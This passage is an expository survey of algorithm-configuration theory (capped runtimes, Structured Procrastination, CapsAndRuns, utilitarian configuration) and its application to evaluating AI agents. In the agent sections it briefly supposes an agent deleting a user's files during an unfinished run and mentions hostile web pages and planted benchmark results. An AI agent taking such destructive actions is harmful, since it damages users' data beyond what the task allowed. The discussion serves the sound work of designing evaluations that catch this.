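Weisz and colleagues consider a run that takes b minutes with probability 1/b and no time otherwise, where the evaluator does not know b. The mean is b × 1/b = 1 minute, however large b is. But until the evaluator has seen a long run, the results put no upper limit on the mean. An evaluator would expect a thousand instant runs in a row from a configuration whose runs are always instant (a mean of 0 minutes), from one that takes a million minutes once in a million runs (1 minute), and from one that takes 100 million minutes once in a million runs (100 minutes).

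A sampling method needs about 3b runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a long run, and the long run itself takes b minutes. Any such method therefore needs time of order b to learn that the mean is 1. Since b can be arbitrarily large, so can the time, no matter how few configurations there are or how loose the tolerance ε is.

In *Efficiency Through Procrastination* (2017), Kleinberg, Leyton-Brown and Lucier assume an absolute limit on the length of a run. The limit keeps the time needed to estimate a mean finite, but they point out that the worst-case time still grows in proportion to the limit, even when the best configuration's mean is tiny. They call the rare, enormous runs "black swans".

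### The relaxed goal

The way out is to ask for less. Write R(i) for the mean cost of configuration i without any cap, and OPT for the smallest R(i) among all the configurations. Write R_τ(i) for the mean cost of i when every run stops at a cap τ, with each stopped run counted as costing τ. Configuration i is *(ε,δ)-optimal* if there is some cap τ for which both of these hold:

- R_τ(i) ≤ (1 + ε) · OPT
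- a run of i costs more than τ with probability at most δ.

This solves the problem of not knowing b. If 1/b is at most δ, the evaluator may cap the long runs without knowing how long they are. If 1/b is greater than δ, then b is less than 1/δ, and a long run will almost certainly occur within about 3/δ runs, which is 150 runs when δ = 0.02.

Each exempt case still counts towards the capped mean at the value of the cap, so the evaluator ignores only the amount above the cap.

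The choice of δ can decide which configuration counts as good. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example with 1,000 cases and three configurations. C1 takes 10 ms on every case. C2 takes 11 ms on 990 cases and 1,000 ms on the other ten. C3 takes 5 ms on 800 cases, 100 ms on another 100, and 1,000 ms on the last 100. The table gives the smallest ε for which each configuration is (ε,δ)-optimal.

| Configuration | Uncapped mean | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 |
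|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 10 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | 20.89 ms | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C3 | 114 ms | 0 | 1.4 | 10.4 |

With δ = 0.2, C3 counts as fully optimal although its true mean is more than eleven times the best. This happens because the definition caps the candidate's runtimes but compares them with an uncapped optimum. The uncapped optimum is also a problem when there are cases that no configuration ever finishes, because OPT is then infinite and every configuration is (ε,δ)-optimal.

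### The price of a smaller exemption

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any procedure that finds an (ε,δ)-optimal configuration at least half the time needs running time of order

n · OPT / (ε²δ),

where n is the number of configurations. Halving δ doubles the work, and halving ε quadruples it.

The proof constructs a hard problem in which the configurations differ only in how often their runs are slow. With δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, nearly every run takes one minute, but 4% of an ordinary configuration's runs take 50 minutes. For one special configuration, only 3.2% of runs are that slow. To find it, the evaluator has to test all n configurations, start on the order of 1/δ runs to see each slow run, and see on the order of 1/ε² slow runs per configuration to notice that they are less frequent. Multiplying these three numbers gives the formula.

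The procedures below come within logarithmic factors of this bound. They differ in how much prior information they require and how much they save when the problem is easier than the worst case.

### Short runs first

Successive elimination and other ordinary races get no information from a run until it ends, so one bad choice at the start can delay everything else. Suppose one of ten configurations takes a minute per case and the other nine take a week. An evaluator who picks one at random and runs it to completion has a 90% chance of waiting a week. Kleinberg and colleagues show that this problem affects every method that sets its caps from the best run so far or uses only a fixed maximum, including F-Race and irace.

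Their alternative, Structured Procrastination, takes its name from the philosopher John Perry's advice to put off a daunting task by doing other useful ones. It works as follows:

1. Give every configuration a queue of randomly drawn cases, all with a very short cap. The sequence of cases is the same for every configuration.
2. Choose the configuration with the lowest average cost so far, counting each unfinished run at its cap.
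3. Run the case at the head of that configuration's queue. If it finishes, record the cost and add a fresh case. If it doesn't, double its cap and send it to the back of the queue.
4. Repeat until someone interrupts the search, then return the configuration that has had the most running time.

Restarting runs from scratch wastes some time, but the doubling limits the waste. A case that needs 65 minutes fails at caps of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 minutes before it succeeds. The total is 192 minutes, just under three times as long as a single uninterrupted run.

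On the three configurations above, the procedure first raises the caps to 8 milliseconds. C3 then averages 5.6 milliseconds because it finishes 80% of its cases in 5, while C1 and C2 average 8, so the procedure concentrates on C3. An evaluator who stopped here would get C3 and a reported δ above 0.2. As the search continues, C3's queue fills with unfinished cases. Their caps double to 16, which raises C3's average to about 7.2, and then to 32, which raises it to about 10.4. The procedure then returns to C1 and C2, finds that C1 finishes every case in 10, and stays with C1. The longer it tests C1 without meeting a slow case, the rarer such cases must be, so the reported δ keeps falling.

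That δ is √(1 + ε) times the length of the winner's queue divided by the number of cases it has started. With ε = 0.2, 100,000 cases started and 10,000 still in the queue, δ is 0.11. The procedure returns the most-tested configuration rather than the one with the lowest average, because a few outliers just before the interruption could raise a well-tested configuration's average above that of a rival with very few results.

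The evaluator still has to set ε and the maximum length of a run in advance. Structured Procrastination also measures every configuration as carefully as the worst case would require, even the obviously slow ones.

### Guessing the optimum

LeapsAndBounds needs no maximum run length. It starts with a low guess θ for the best configuration's mean run time and checks whether any configuration can meet it. Each configuration gets the same b cases, a cap of 4θ/(3δ) on each run, and a total budget of bθ. A configuration that uses up its budget has an average run time of at least θ and fails. If any configuration stays under budget, the procedure returns the one with the lowest average; otherwise it doubles θ and tries again.

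The cap is set at 4θ/(3δ), so if the average run uses less than θ, fewer than 3δ/4 of the runs can have hit the cap. The remaining δ/4 allows for sampling error, so the true share of runs that would exceed the cap is very likely no more than δ.

The next table applies these rules to the example of 1,000 tasks, in which 980 take 1 minute and 20 take 10 hours. It leaves out sampling error and uses an initial guess of 1 minute.

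| Guess θ | Cap with δ = 0.04 | Average cost | Cap with δ = 0.02 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 33 min | 1.6 min | 67 min | 2.3 min |
| 2 min | 67 min | 2.3 min | 133 min | 3.6 min |
| 4 min | 133 min | 3.6 min, passes | 267 min | 6.3 min |
| 8 min | | | 533 min | 11.6 min |
| 16 min | | | 1,067 min | 13.0 min, passes |

With δ = 0.04, the search ends with a cap of 133 minutes and leaves the ten-hour tasks unfinished. With δ = 0.02, it runs all of them to the end, because they make up exactly 2% of the benchmark and the margin allows fewer than 1.5% of the runs to hit the cap. An evaluator who wants to be sure of leaving out 2% of cases has to set δ somewhat higher than 0.02.

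The total budget limits how much time the evaluator can spend on a terrible configuration. Even one that hangs on every case uses at most bθ in each phase, the same limit as for a good one. Because the guess doubles with each phase, all the earlier phases together take roughly as long as the last.

The number of cases is large, however. In phase k it is

b = 44 · ln( 6nk(k+1)/ζ ) / (δε²).

For eight configurations with ζ = 0.05 and ε = δ = 0.2, this comes to about 41,600 cases per configuration in the first phase, or 416,000 with δ = 0.02. Weisz and colleagues did not try to minimise the constant. They also give a version that stops earlier when costs vary little from case to case, in which the number of cases grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Even so, in this eight-configuration example, its stopping rule cannot accept a configuration early until after about 3,800 runs.

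LeapsAndBounds also returns nothing until some configuration meets the guess. The evaluator can't predict when that will happen, so they may run out of budget before getting an answer.

### Always run the most promising configuration

*Procrastinating with Confidence* (Kleinberg, Lucier and colleagues, 2019) presents Structured Procrastination with Confidence, a procedure designed to be interruptible at any time and to spend little time on bad configurations. It keeps the queues and the doubling caps but changes the rule for choosing what to run. It always runs the configuration with the smallest lower bound on mean running time, a value that the true mean is very unlikely to be below. An untested configuration has a low bound, so it gets tested. A slow configuration's bound soon rises above the best configuration's mean, and from then on the slow configuration gets almost no running time.

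The bound gives little weight to long runs until there are enough of them to be reliable. For example, suppose a configuration has 10,000 cases at the 100,000th step of the search. If half of its runs took longer than some time x, the formula counts that share as 44%. If 2% did, it counts the share as zero. With 20,000 cases, the same 2% would count as 1.4%. A rare, slow case therefore cannot eliminate a configuration by itself.

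Two configurations are enough to show how much time this saves. One takes 100 milliseconds on every case and the other takes 1,000. Runs last at least 1 millisecond and at most 2²⁰ milliseconds, about 17 minutes, and ε and ζ are both 0.1. Under the formulas in the original Structured Procrastination, each queue grows to about 33,500 cases. Each case has to fail at seven caps from 1 to 64 milliseconds before the faster configuration finishes anything, and that takes 2.4 hours. In the newer procedure the length of the queue does not depend on ε. About 390 cases per configuration are enough, and it gets to the same point in under two minutes. (The example in the 2019 paper gives two conflicting queue lengths, so these figures come from the pseudocode.)

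A configuration that is far from optimal therefore adds 1/(ε_i²δ_i) to the worst-case running time instead of 1/(ε²δ), where ε_i and δ_i are the loosest standards that it still fails. Such configurations can be very common. In data on the SPEAR solver, Kleinberg and colleagues found that with δ = 0.5, about 95% of the configurations took at least 100 times as long as an optimal one.

### The minisat experiments

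Most of the experimental evidence comes from one data set. Weisz and colleagues ran 972 configurations of minisat, an open-source program for logical satisfiability problems, on 20,118 generated instances, with a 15-minute limit on each run. The runs took about 83 years of processor time. Researchers can simulate any search procedure on this data by looking up the recorded times.

With ε = δ = 0.2 and ζ = 0.1, LeapsAndBounds needed 933.5 CPU days and Structured Procrastination needed 1,850. Both chose the configuration with the best mean after excluding the worst 20% of runs. When stopped runs could be resumed, the totals fell to 368.5 and 1,169 CPU days.

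Kleinberg and colleagues then tried LeapsAndBounds with 153 combinations of ε and δ, and every run took at least 100 CPU days. Their own procedure found a configuration in the top 1% after about 10 days, settled on a fairly good one after about 100, and reached the best in the data set after about 525. The settings for LeapsAndBounds were also hard to choose, because different combinations led to very different running times, often for the same final configuration.

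Finding a good configuration can take much less computation than proving that it is good. An evaluator at the 10-day point would not have known how good the choice was. Kleinberg and colleagues knew because they had the complete data. To certify the result, the evaluator needs the winner to have started enough cases. By their formula, guaranteeing ε = δ = 0.2 with 95% confidence in a search of a million steps requires about 285,000 cases for the winner alone. In later tests, Weisz, György and colleagues, in *ImpatientCapsAndRuns* (2020), found that the procedure identified good configurations, but in seven of nine scenarios it could not certify the required ε and δ even after running for twice as long as the slowest alternative.

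### Comparison with a capped optimum

*CapsAndRuns* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2019) changed the standard of comparison. It caps the chosen configuration's runs so that the worst δ share is exempt, then compares the capped mean with the best mean any configuration achieves when the cap exempts its worst δ/2. In the thousand-task example with δ = 0.04, this lowers the standard from the uncapped mean of 13 minutes to 1 minute, so a configuration with a capped mean of 5 minutes no longer passes. The comparison also still makes sense when a few cases are impossible. The paper's slides describe a δ share of the instances as "hopelessly hard" and not worth solving.

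No procedure could verify a comparison that used the same δ on both sides. Suppose δ = 0.02 and exactly 2% of a configuration's cases take ten hours. All of them are exempt, and the capped mean is 1 minute. If the share is 2.1% instead, the cap that exempts at most 2% of cases rises to ten hours, and the capped mean is 13.6 minutes. No sample of practical size can distinguish 2% from 2.1%. Using δ/2 on one side leaves a gap wide enough for sampling error.

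CapsAndRuns first sets a separate cap for each configuration. The evaluator starts a batch of cases in parallel, waits until a share of 1 − 3δ/4 has finished, and uses the time the last of these took as the cap. For eight configurations with δ = 0.2 and ζ = 0.05, later refinements set the batch at 750 cases, so the cap is the time at which the 638th finishes. CapsAndRuns then races the configurations on their capped running times, using empirical Bernstein bounds. The total time now depends on the capped optimum rather than the uncapped one, which may be far larger.

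The first phase takes a lot of computation if there are many bad configurations, because all configurations run in parallel until one has a cap. ImpatientCapsAndRuns begins with a small batch to get a rough upper bound on the best running time. It then tests each new configuration on a fixed number of cases that does not depend on ε or δ, and discards any that cannot finish 80% of them within a time limit based on that bound. The procedure draws configurations at random from a pool that may be infinite, and its guarantee compares the winner with the top fraction γ of the pool. An evaluator has to draw 299 configurations to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the top 1%.

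The table gives the CPU days in Weisz and colleagues' experiments with ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01. CPLEX is a commercial program for optimisation problems.

| Data | CapsAndRuns | CapsAndRuns with a smaller first phase | ImpatientCapsAndRuns | Survivors of the short test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minisat | 771 | 452 | 467 | 395 of 724 |
| CPLEX on auctions | 2,549 | 1,098 | 420 | 26 of 724 |
| CPLEX on wildlife conservation | 15,658 | 7,526 | 4,072 | 97 of 724 |

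All three versions chose configurations of similar quality. The short test helps when most configurations are bad, but it does not help on minisat, where more than half survive it. The largest gains are on the CPLEX data, whose run times Weisz and colleagues predicted with a statistical model fitted to real runs. They concede that none of the earlier procedures with guarantees was competitive in practice with heuristics such as irace, which drop weak configurations after a few runs.

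### From solvers to AI agents

An evaluator of AI agents can also give every task a small initial limit on minutes, tokens or dollars, then raise the limit only for unfinished tasks. That way, the easy tasks produce results before the hard ones have used much of the budget.

In the solver papers, a case is a problem instance together with a random seed, so a restarted run repeats its earlier steps exactly. A restarted agent usually takes a different path, so restarting it is not equivalent to extending its run. If it fails to finish in 10 minutes and then succeeds in 5 on the next attempt, it has had two tries at a task for which other configurations may have needed only one. Evaluators can avoid this by saving the transcript and sandbox state and resuming from there. In the minisat data, resuming also cut the total running time of LeapsAndBounds by 60%.

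The sample sizes are a more serious obstacle. With 41,600 cases for each of eight configurations, LeapsAndBounds could use up to 333,000 runs in its first phase. At $1.84 a run, the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, that would cost about $600,000. Most agent benchmarks also have too few tasks. If an agent finishes all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 within the cap, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent would exceed the cap on fewer than about 3.4% of similar tasks. Supporting δ = 0.02 takes about 150 tasks with no timeouts, before any comparison of costs.

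The theory fits AI agents worst in how it treats outcomes. It applies to parameters that, as Weisz and colleagues describe them, affect only how long a solver takes, not the quality of its solution, so a solver that finishes has solved the problem. An agent can finish quickly with a wrong answer, and one that gives up on every task after a minute would have a low mean running time. Schede and colleagues treat running time and solution quality as separate objectives, and a procedure for the first does not necessarily work for the second.

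One repair is to count a run as finished only when the agent has solved the task. The mean then measures the time needed to succeed, but δ has to cover every task the agent can't solve. In the tests on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-6 Astra left 40 of 77 tasks unsolved, or 52%. The capped comparison in CapsAndRuns needs some configuration whose unsolved share is at most δ/2. If Astra were the best one available, δ would have to be at least 1.04, which is impossible for a share. An evaluator could instead count every unsolved task as taking the full three hours. The mean would then be finite, but failed runs would account for most of it, and the guarantee would mainly concern how often agents fail rather than how fast they work.

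Capping a run also loses more information for an agent than for a solver, because we don't learn how the agent's run would have ended or how much longer it would have taken. With another hour, the agent might have solved the task, made no progress or deleted the user's files, but all three are recorded as the same capped runtime.

### What happens in the exempt share

(ε,δ)-optimality limits only the size of the exempt share. A run in that share might finish one second after the cap or never finish, and what the agent does during the run does not affect the guarantee. If two configurations have the same capped mean, none of these procedures gives a basis for preferring the one whose exempt runs are harmless.

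The exempt cases also differ between configurations, because δ applies to each configuration's own hardest cases. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, one agent may exceed its cap on 20 database tasks and another on 20 web tasks. Both can be (ε,0.02)-optimal, so an evaluator who chooses between them also chooses which kind of task has no guarantee.

The ignored share, δ, measures how frequent the cases are, regardless of their importance. If hostile web pages make up 1% of a benchmark and all make the agent run past its cap, a guarantee with δ = 0.02 holds however the agent behaves on them. Run times cannot show whether harmful failures are concentrated in such cases, so that requires other evidence about AI systems.

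Reducing the failure probability ζ makes the guarantee more certain but still exempts the same share of cases. Reducing δ exempts fewer cases, but the required evaluation budget grows in proportion to 1/δ, without limit as δ approaches zero. An evaluator unwilling to exempt any case has to change what the procedure optimises, for example by limiting how much a single case can count.

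## Can hard cases be kept by limiting how much each one counts?

A ten-hour task can dominate a mean running time because running time has no upper limit. In *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022) instead propose averaging a utility u(t), the value of an answer that arrives after time t. It is 1 for an instant answer and falls towards 0 as the wait grows. Hard cases stay in the average, but on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks no single task can change it by more than 0.001, however long it runs.

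Their motivating example compares two algorithms on 100 problems. A solves 99 of them in a second each and is still working on the last one after ten days. B runs for ten days on every problem and solves none. Most people would choose A, but A doesn't necessarily have the lower mean runtime. B might need only a few more minutes per problem, while A's last problem might take a hundred years. If a bug keeps the long runs from ever ending, both means are infinite and the algorithms tie.

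### The axioms behind the utility

Graham and colleagues derive the utility from six assumptions about how a person chooses between algorithms:

1. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
2. In a lottery between two algorithms, a higher chance of the better one is better.
3. If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Swapping an outcome in a lottery for another that the person likes equally well does not change how good the lottery is.
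5. A certain running time is at least as good as any algorithm that always takes that long or longer.
6. Solving the problem before the cap is strictly better than not solving it.

The first four assumptions adapt the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The last two are specific to running time. If a person's preferences satisfy all six, that person ranks algorithms by average utility, and only the scale of u is arbitrary. The third assumption also gives a way to measure u. If a person is indifferent between waiting an hour for an answer and taking a gamble with a 40% chance of an instant answer and a 60% chance of none, then u(1 hour) is 0.4.

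By this standard, it is strange to minimise the capped mean running time. Suppose an answer is worth v dollars and each second of computing costs one dollar. A run that finishes in t seconds earns v − t dollars, and a run that stops at the cap loses one dollar for every second up to the cap. Minimising the capped mean is the same as maximising average earnings with v = 0, which treats the answers as worthless.

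If an answer keeps its full value until an unknown deadline, u(t) is the probability that the deadline has not passed by time t. Graham and colleagues recommend the distribution of deadlines that assumes the least beyond what the person knows. If the person knows only the latest possible deadline, u falls in a straight line to zero. If they know only the average deadline, u is an exponential curve, and if they know only its order of magnitude, u is a Pareto curve. The simplest Pareto curve stays at 1 up to some time and then halves whenever the running time doubles.

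### How much a cap can hide

These papers write κ for the cap, which earlier formulas called τ. Let U be a configuration's true average utility and F(κ) the share of its runs that finish by κ. Let U(κ) be the average when every run stops at κ and a stopped run scores u(κ). Finished runs contribute the same amount to both averages. A stopped run would have finished later or never, so its true utility is between 0 and u(κ). The capped average is therefore too high by at most u(κ) for each stopped run:

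U(κ) − u(κ)(1 − F(κ)) ≤ U ≤ U(κ).

In the thousand-task example (980 tasks of 1 minute, 20 of 10 hours), suppose the utility u of a run is 1 if it takes up to a minute and 1/t if it takes a longer time of t minutes. With a cap κ of 10 minutes, u(κ) is 0.1 and 2% of runs are unfinished, so capping changes the average utility by at most 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The capped average is 0.982, and the true average is at least 0.980. If the 20 long tasks took 100 hours instead of 10, the mean running time would rise from 13 minutes to 121, but the true average utility would still be between 0.980 and 0.982.

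This also removes the obstacle that made it necessary to discard a share of runs. A thousand instant runs in a row still put no upper limit on the mean runtime, but they show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of runs are slow, and therefore that the average utility is above 0.997.

The utility also works for agents that fail on more than half their tasks, for which CapsAndRuns would have to discard a larger share of tasks than it allows. If the evaluator scores unsolved tasks as zero, they lower the average. When u is 1 up to a time limit and 0 afterwards, the average utility is the share of tasks solved within the limit, which many agent benchmarks already report.

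### Capping error and sampling error

The 0.002 covers only what the cap hides. The evaluator also has a limited number of runs, which adds sampling error. In Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2023), in *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, the interval around each configuration's utility has a width of at most

2·√( ln(4n/ζ) / (2m) ) + u(κ)(1 − F(κ)),

where m is the number of runs for each of the n configurations. With eight configurations, 1,000 runs each and ζ = 0.05, the first term is 0.114 and the second is still 0.002. More time on the long tasks would barely narrow the interval. It would take about 3.2 million runs per configuration to reduce the sampling term to 0.002 as well.

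The total time needed no longer depends on the mean running time. To estimate one configuration's utility to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the method in the 2022 paper needs 666 runs, each capped at the time when u falls to 0.05, which is 20 minutes for the curve above. The runs would take about 15 hours on the thousand-task benchmark, and at most 666 × 20 minutes, or just over nine days, even for a configuration with an infinite mean running time.

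A tighter tolerance requires more runs and a longer cap, and how much longer depends on u. Halving the tolerance doubles the cap for the 1/t curve but adds only a fixed amount to it for an exponential curve.

### Utilitarian Procrastination

An evaluator could fix the tolerance and the cap in advance, but a bad choice of cap wastes many runs. With eight configurations, ζ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.15, the simplest procedure in the 2023 paper needs about 1,150 runs per configuration if u(κ) is 0.05, and 4,600 if it is 0.1. If u(κ) is 0.14, the procedure needs 115,000, because u(κ) is then almost as large as the tolerance.

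Utilitarian Procrastination chooses the cap as it goes:

1. Give every configuration a very short cap.
2. In each round, add one new case for every surviving configuration and compute an upper and a lower bound on its utility. The lower bound counts every stopped run as worth nothing.
3. Drop any configuration whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound.
4. Double a configuration's cap when its capping error is at least as large as its sampling error, and repeat its runs with the new cap.
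5. When someone interrupts the search, return the configuration with the highest lower bound.

The fourth step decides how much of the budget goes to hard cases. Suppose there are eight configurations, ζ = 0.05, and the current cap is 2 minutes, where the 1/t curve gives u = 0.5. If half of a configuration's runs are unfinished, the capping error is 0.25, and the procedure doubles the cap after about 700 cases. If 2% are unfinished, the capping error is 0.01, and the cap stays at 2 minutes until about 717,000 cases. The procedure leaves those 2% unfinished because other uncertainties are far larger, not because of a rule to ignore them.

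The guarantee is anytime. After m cases per surviving configuration, the selected one is within

ε = 3·√( ln(11nm⁴/ζ) / (2m) )

of the best, with probability at least 1 − ζ. For eight configurations and ζ = 0.05, this gives 0.40 after 1,000 cases, 0.14 after 10,000 and 0.05 after 100,000. The bounds computed during a search can be tighter, but few agent benchmarks have even 1,000 tasks. The utility removes the dependence on extremely long runs and leaves the ordinary need for a large sample.

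### The prover and the skeptic

Graham and colleagues use a thought experiment to find out how short the caps could be. A prover knows every configuration's full distribution of running times and wants to convince a skeptic that one configuration is within ε of the best. The skeptic sees each distribution exactly, without sampling error, but only up to a cap that the prover chooses.

The skeptic assumes that the recommended configuration's unfinished runs never end and are worth 0, while every rival's unfinished runs end just after the cap and are worth u(κ). The prover succeeds only if the recommended configuration still comes within ε of every rival. If it doesn't, some possible distributions beyond the caps would make the recommendation wrong.

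Bad configurations can have shorter caps. If a configuration's true utility is Δ below the best, a cap κ is long enough once u(κ)(1 − F(κ)) is at most Δ + ε/2. With ε = 0.1 and the 1/t curve, a configuration that trails the best by 0.3 needs a cap of less than three minutes, even if none of its runs have finished by then. One that ties with the best and has half its runs unfinished needs 10 minutes. For some inputs, every method needs caps long enough to bring u(κ)(1 − F(κ)) down to Δ + ε.

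Utilitarian Procrastination comes fairly close to this limit. Its caps are at most twice the time needed to bring the same quantity below about 0.24ε, but the guarantee does not account for Δ. Graham and colleagues say they would have liked to prove the stronger result.

Utilitarian Procrastination was tested against only the fixed-cap procedure, using the recorded minisat runs and two sets of predicted CPLEX running times. The fixed-cap procedure was hard to beat when its cap suited the utility function, but Utilitarian Procrastination could be much faster when the cap was ten times too long.

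### COUP

Utilitarian Procrastination keeps running a weak configuration until it can prove that another is better, and it needs a fixed list of configurations. Graham and Leyton-Brown (2024) address both problems in *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration for Infinite Parameter Spaces*. Their procedure for a fixed list, OUP, always gives the next run to the configuration with the highest upper bound. A weak configuration gets no more runs once its confidence interval is narrower than the gap between it and the best configuration. Utilitarian Procrastination eliminates it only once the combined width of its interval and the best configuration's interval is smaller than that gap. If the two intervals are equally wide and mostly due to sampling error, this takes about four times as many runs. In the experiments, OUP proved that its choice was within a useful tolerance of the best at least ten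 times faster than Utilitarian Procrastination.

COUP (Continuous, Optimistic Utilitarian Procrastination) extends this to an infinite pool, such as all values of a continuous parameter. It works in phases, each with more randomly drawn configurations and a tighter tolerance than the last. After each phase, the winner is within ε of the best configuration outside the top share γ of the pool. With γ = 0.01 and ζ = 0.05, the first phase needs 419 configurations. COUP's guarantee therefore still excludes a share of the best configurations, rather than a share of the hardest cases.

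Graham and Leyton-Brown also changed the rule for doubling the cap. The old rule assigned all the sampling error to one side of the comparison. Part of that error concerns the share of runs beyond the cap, so the new rule compares the total uncertainty about runs below the cap with that about runs above it. This change made both OUP and Utilitarian Procrastination faster.

On the same three data sets, they compared OUP and COUP with five other procedures that have some form of guarantee, including ImpatientCapsAndRuns and Hyperband, an extension of successive halving. OUP and COUP eventually converged on the best configuration in all five repetitions. Hyperband found a good configuration sooner on the wildlife-conservation data but never reached the best one.

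### The 2025 version and SMAC

*Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown, 2025) made four further changes. The first replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a bound that is tighter for averages near 0 or 1. For an average utility of 0.98 over 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's margin at a single look with ζ = 0.05 is ±0.043, while the tighter bound gives a range from 0.966 to 0.990. The second runs two configurations at each step, the one with the highest average and the rival with the highest upper bound, to separate them.

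The other two changes concern new configurations. COUP now adds a configuration when the possible gain from exploring exceeds the gain from testing the existing ones further, so the user no longer has to set a schedule. A statistical model trained on earlier runs proposes every second new configuration. The rest are still chosen at random because the guarantee about γ depends on random draws.

They compared this version of COUP with SMAC, which they describe as the most widely used heuristic tool for algorithm configuration. SMAC also uses a model to find promising settings but offers no guarantee. They tested four solvers on 20 sets of problems, with four days of live runs for each of the 80 combinations. In 71 combinations, the two tools' final utilities differed by no more than 10% of the best utility either found. SMAC was ahead by more than that in five and COUP in four. The guarantees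 varied more, and every solver had at least one problem set on which COUP could not prove a good tolerance in the time available.

The comparison used only one heuristic tool and one utility function. It also gives little information about slow cases, because validation runs stopped at 60 seconds. Utility fell from 1 at a millisecond to 0 at an hour, in proportion to the logarithm of the time, so it was still 0.27 at 60 seconds. The experiment therefore could not distinguish a run that would have finished at 61 seconds from one that would never have finished, although their utilities differ by 0.27. Graham and colleagues are inclined to recommend procedures with guarantees for practical use, but they plan to test with more utility functions and heuristic tools before calling the claim definitive.

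### Does the choice of u replace the choice of δ?

There is no longer a discarded share δ, but u now determines how much slow cases matter. We can compare the configuration from the thousand-task example with one that takes 10 minutes on every task.

| Utility function | Fast with 20 long tasks | Steady | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 up to an hour, then 0 | 0.980 | 1.000 | Steady |
| Straight line to 0 at 1 hour | 0.964 | 0.833 | Fast |
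| Straight line to 0 at 10 hours | 0.978 | 0.983 | Steady |
| 1 up to a minute, then 1/t | 0.980 | 0.100 | Fast |

The choice of utility function also matters on real data. In the 2022 paper, Graham and colleagues picked the best minisat configuration for each of four utility functions and scored it with the other three. Some mismatches lost almost no utility, but the worst kept only 63% of what was achievable. When they scored the parallel track of the 2021 International SAT Competition, a contest for solvers of logical satisfiability problems, each utility function produced a different top three.

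Graham and Leyton-Brown don't regard this as a flaw. They think no solver is objectively best and every scoring rule already contains a judgement about time. Stating the function u in advance makes that judgement explicit and lets people derive it from deadlines and costs. This is a fair reply, since an evaluator can ask a user what an answer is worth after an hour but has no comparable basis for asking what share of cases to ignore. Graham and Leyton-Brown concede, however, that users often find it hard to come up with the right function.

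The 2025 paper therefore shows how to check whether a conclusion holds for other choices of u. If one solver has finished at least as many problems as another at every point in time, and more at some point, no utility function ranks it lower. In the 2023 SAT Competition, the winner had this advantage over only two other solvers. It also led the solver in 21st place at all times after about 10 seconds, so it ranks above that solver under any utility function that treats all finishing times within the first 10 seconds as equally good.

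The competition scores a solved problem by its running time and an unsolved one as twice the 5,000-second limit. The winner stays first whatever the penalty for unsolved problems, and also with shorter limits down to about 1,000 seconds. Below that, the fourth-placed solver is usually best. Across the 42 solvers, replacing the factor of two with an unlimited penalty changes a solver's rank by less than one place on average. Cutting the limit to 1,000 seconds changes it by about four places, and cutting it to 10 seconds changes it by twelve. For someone who doesn't know their own time limit, Graham and colleagues suggest the fourth-placed solver, which is never far from the best.

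The check needs data from long runs. The competition gave every solver up to 5,000 seconds on every problem, but an adaptive evaluation saves money by stopping much earlier. Suppose an evaluator has used the 1/t curve with a 10-minute cap, then wants to check a utility function that keeps its full value for an hour. u(κ) is then 1 instead of 0.1, so the 2% of runs left unfinished cause a capping error of up to 0.02, ten times the previous limit. The evaluator can rule out a large error from early capping only for utility functions that have already fallen far by the time of the cap.

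### When an unfinished run is also dangerous

Suppose two agents have identical running times and each leaves 20 of 1,000 tasks unfinished after 10 minutes. In those 20 runs, the first agent keeps retrying a download, while the second deletes the user's files. Their average utilities are the same, and longer runs would not separate them, because the utility function u(t) depends only on time. An evaluator who reads the logs can see the difference but cannot include it in the score.

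The theory rules out such differences because it represents each algorithm by its distribution of running times and assumes that all finished runs give equally good answers. Graham and colleagues defend the fourth axiom partly by arguing that a person can always stop a run and fall back on some default, so that "we never have to accept large losses". This is reasonable for a solver, which wastes only computing time, but if an agent deletes files at minute three, stopping it at minute 10 does not restore them.

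They also extend the theory to answers of different quality, which allows a penalty for finishing quickly with a wrong answer. But the extension does not solve the problem of harm, because the lowest quality it allows is that of the default action. No outcome can therefore rate worse than doing nothing, and every run that reaches the cap gets the minimum score whatever happened during it.

An evaluator could extend the scale downwards and score a destructive run as, say, −100. But the method needs little compute because its scores span a narrow range, and this change would widen that range. An unfinished run that scores 0.1 at the cap might turn out to score −100, so if 2% of runs were unfinished, the capped average could be too high by 0.02 × 100.1, or about 2, instead of 0.002. Hoeffding's margin also grows with the range, and for 1,000 runs it would be 4.3, on a scale where an instant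 answer and no answer differ by 1. A few rare cases could again determine most of the average, as they did with mean running time.

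## What if some results are corrupted or planted?

Limiting how much each case counts also limits the damage from a false result, but the false result stays in the data. A grader may reject correct solutions, a model may have seen the answers during training, and people may cast fake votes or plant tasks that favour one model. The recorded result is then no evidence of how the configuration would do on a fair test. Such results make up the contaminated share η, and the rest are honest. The statistician Peter Huber introduced this contamination model in 1964.

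The evaluator doesn't know which results are false but needs an upper limit on η. The evaluator can get one by checking a random sample by hand. If 300 sampled results are all correct, η is below 1% with 95% confidence.

### Three kinds of adversary

Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, applied Huber's model to the choice between configurations. Each run has a probability η of giving a false result, which can have any value. They define three adversaries:

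- An *oblivious* adversary fixes the false values in advance, whatever the honest results turn out to be. Random recording errors fit this description.
- A *prescient* adversary knows all the honest results, past and future, and which runs will be false, and picks the false values accordingly. An example is someone who sees the complete data before its release but can alter only a random part of it.
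- A *malicious* adversary can also choose which results to falsify, as long as the overall share stays at η. A hacker who tries harder to change some results than others is malicious in this sense.

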